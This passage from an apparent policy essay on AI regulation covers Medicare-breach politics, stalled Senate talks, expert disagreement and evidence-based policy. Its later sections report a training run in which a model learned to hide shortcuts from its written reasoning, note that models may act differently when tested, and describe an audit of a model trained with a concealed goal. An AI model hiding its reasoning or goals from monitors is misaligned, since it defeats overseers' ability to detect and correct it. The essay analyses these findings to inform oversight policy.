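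Albanese called the direct effects minor. The breach still met the conditions Birkland found for a focusing event, because Australians care about Medicare, the cause was clear and officials were already preparing a law.

In Washington a similar opportunity lasted about two weeks. On 14 September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee might advance that week, and that OpenAI was their strongest supporter. A day later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) attributed their push to panic over AI. The letter from ARI and its allies followed on 16 September, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for binding standards.

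By 29 September the Commerce Committee's talks had stalled, and senators might not introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, though the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The incidents had given senators a reason to talk, but the senators still had no text that enough of them would support.

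President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord the same day news of the stalled talks appeared. Basu interprets the Accord as Washington's response to the safety failures, but he reports that Trump presented it as proof that a divided industry could govern itself, and he quotes no official who gives an incident as the reason. The Accord's wording is better evidence of a connection, since it says companies should keep models from getting out of test environments.

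| Event | What followed | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach in June, public in September | Australia's plan for a regulator, 10 November | Albanese gave the breach as the reason, but was already preparing laws |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed in July | California's investigation in August and lawsuit in November | Both are about the break-in itself |
| The summer's incidents together | White House Accord, 29 September | The text covers escapes from test environments |
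| OpenAI's training pause, 20 September to 1 October | The same Accord | Dates only |
| AISI's report on its hardest hacking test, 1 December | SAFE AI draft, 2 December | Dates only, and the sponsors must have written most of it earlier |

The training pause did change some rules, but only OpenAI's own. In ten years, people could easily be tempted to combine the pause, the Accord and the December bills into a single story of crisis and response. People often do the same with the history of central banking, treating the inflation of the 1970s as the cause of laws that governments passed in the 1990s.

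### How far experts agree

Most macroeconomists of the 1980s accepted that a government could not keep unemployment low for long by surprising people with inflation. They still argued about the remedy, and the economic cases suggest that consensus mattered less than it seems. AI experts disagree about the more basic question of whether a serious danger will arrive and how soon it might.

The nearest thing to an official consensus is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition, published in January 2025, summarised research without recommending policies, and recorded wide disagreement about the most extreme risks. It described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their measures may prove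 useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, a dangerous ability may appear before they have any protection against it.

Two publications from November 2026 show how much informed people still disagree. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress substantially. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

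Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They point out that AI does much better on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on open-ended ones. Their priorities are institutional reform and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

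The two groups therefore disagree less about models than about what happens after a company builds one. If the AI Futures Project is right, a government that wants to limit automated AI research may have about a year to get the power to do so. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, that power may be less valuable than better defenses for hospitals and electricity grids. A duty to report incidents makes sense on either view.

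Past forecasts offer some help in choosing between them. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94 per cent by September. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

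This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown. It is much weaker evidence about danger, because revenue and mathematics scores do not measure how often models cause harm or how well society copes, so someone who was right about all of Todd's questions could still be wrong about a catastrophe.

Companies' own warnings may also carry some weight with officials. Basu reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* contrasts this openness with the fossil fuel industry, where few people acknowledged the climate problem for decades. A company's admission of risk is more persuasive than a denial because the admission could lower its share price. But such a warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and companies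 list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Evidence before rules, or rules to get evidence

Opponents of early regulation often ask for stronger evidence first. Governor Newsom's veto of Wiener's first bill said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to get.

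Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A good record can hide the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke up on its tenth. The companies facing regulation also produce and fund much of the research. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI conference should help experts reach agreement, but Casper and colleagues found Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted there in 2023.

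Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues think that ignorance can be a fair reason to delay a substantive rule, since a mistaken ban is costly. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. A company that has to register a large model unnecessarily loses only some staff time.

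They list 15 such rules, including risk assessments, outside tests, incident reports and whistleblower protection. As of February 2025, the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute. They argue that voluntary disclosure would not make up for the missing rules, because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later cite in court.

Casper and colleagues also compare some demands for evidence to campaigns by tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay action. Industry did much the same over acid rain. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which asked for "a high evidentiary standard" before highly committal policies, because five of the seventeen had business interests that the article did not disclose. An undisclosed interest is a good reason to read an argument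 more carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

The case against acting early has serious defenders without such interests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on AI escaping human control, because there are no past cases from which to calculate one. Martin Casado, who does have a financial interest as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to establish first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. A 2026 article in Resources responds with the climate economist Martin Weitzman's argument that a possible catastrophe can justify strong policy even if it is unlikely. Neither side knows how likely a catastrophe is, but they reach opposite conclusions because one worries more about irreversible harm and the other about costly rules based on guesses.

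The history of acid rain regulation partly supports each view. The 1977 law requiring scrubbers was a substantive rule adopted too early, since it locked companies into one expensive remedy. The 1990 requirement to measure emissions continuously was a process rule, and it produced data that later researchers and regulators used. But the 1990 cap was also a substantive rule, and it proved well worth having, although Congress had not foreseen most of its benefits.

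California's legislators ended up close to Casper and colleagues' position. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the article they criticised, helped lead the expert group that advised Newsom after his veto. The group recommended disclosure, and most of SB 53 consists of process rules.

### Goodhart's law inside a model

Sulphur monitors work because measuring the gas in a chimney does not change it, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Training can also change what the model reveals about itself.

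Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, and a person or another model can check that text for signs of cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A regulator who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

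This is a case of Goodhart's law. The text was a useful measure of cheating until the penalty made it a target. Training then improved the text more than it improved the model's honesty. Bank managers knowingly did something similar with the Basel risk weights, but training can produce the same effect in a model without anyone intending it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues at several AI companies and research bodies, proposed that developers measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning and consider this when choosing training methods. Google's accident suggests that a law based on this proposal should not fine companies whenever a model's reasoning mentions cheating, because fines would give them a reason to train the mentions away. A rule against training on the reasoning itself would avoid this problem, as would a duty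 to report when such training happens by accident. Auditors would need access to training records to check compliance, since they could not have found Google's mistake from the finished model alone.

Auditors could also test the reasoning directly by giving a model a hint to the answer, checking whether the hint changes its answer, and seeing whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. If the model used the hint in 100 cases and mentioned it in 40, the reasoning would have omitted the real cause of the answer in the other 60. But developers could also optimize for a published test of this kind, so auditors would have to keep changing it.

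Several research groups reported in late 2026 that written reasoning was becoming a less reliable means of oversight, so a law that protected it might become less useful each year. If models that reason without writing anything down turn out to be faster or more capable, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would also lose customers to rivals that did not, and would want the law to cover those rivals too.

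Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to try to avoid relying on what it writes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to invest more in this research, but he thought the methods were too immature for governments to require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use them.

One experiment suggests how a regulator might eventually judge interpretability methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internals or training data, failed. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show that interpretability alone was enough, because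 the successful teams also searched the training data. They knew there was something suspicious to look for, whereas an auditor who found nothing in an ordinary model could not tell whether the model was safe or the method had missed something. Until researchers can estimate how often these methods miss problems, a legal requirement to pass an interpretability test would risk producing more of the "paper safety" that engineers complain about.

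### Years for laws, months for models

The slower economic ideas took more than a decade to become law, and emissions trading took 24 years. AI developers release major models a few months apart. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth new model in seven weeks. Not every release is a new generation, but if a generation lasted six months, 48 generations would pass in 24 years.

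An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, but soon afterwards Second Thoughts advised safety advocates to plan for the long term, building organisations and relationships with politicians first and leaving specific policies for later. Much of America's large climate law of 2022 consisted of new provisions from groups that had spent years preparing this way. The advice has held up fairly well, since METR and the government institutes existed before most of the laws that now draw on their work. But it assumed that the most serious risks lay in the medium and long term, which the AI Futures Project no longer believes.

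In AI policy, the lack of time to try things out has so far been a bigger problem than slow adoption. A compute threshold went from a research paper to an executive order in about three months. Earlier policies allowed more time for learning. The lead programme ran for years before Congress voted on acid rain, and supervisors watched banks exploit the first Basel weights for a decade before replacing them. An AI rule may be out of date before anyone learns whether it worked.

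Regulators could keep up with AI better if they could revise technical rules without a new law. But that would also make it easier for a government to relax a rule when a company or a rival country was about to get ahead. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be hard to change so that governments wouldn't give in to this kind of temptation. The EPA had no power to lower the sulphur cap, while Europe's carbon cap can be adjusted and attracts constant lobbying. Because AI models change every few months, AI regulators would have to decide whether to change their rules far more often.
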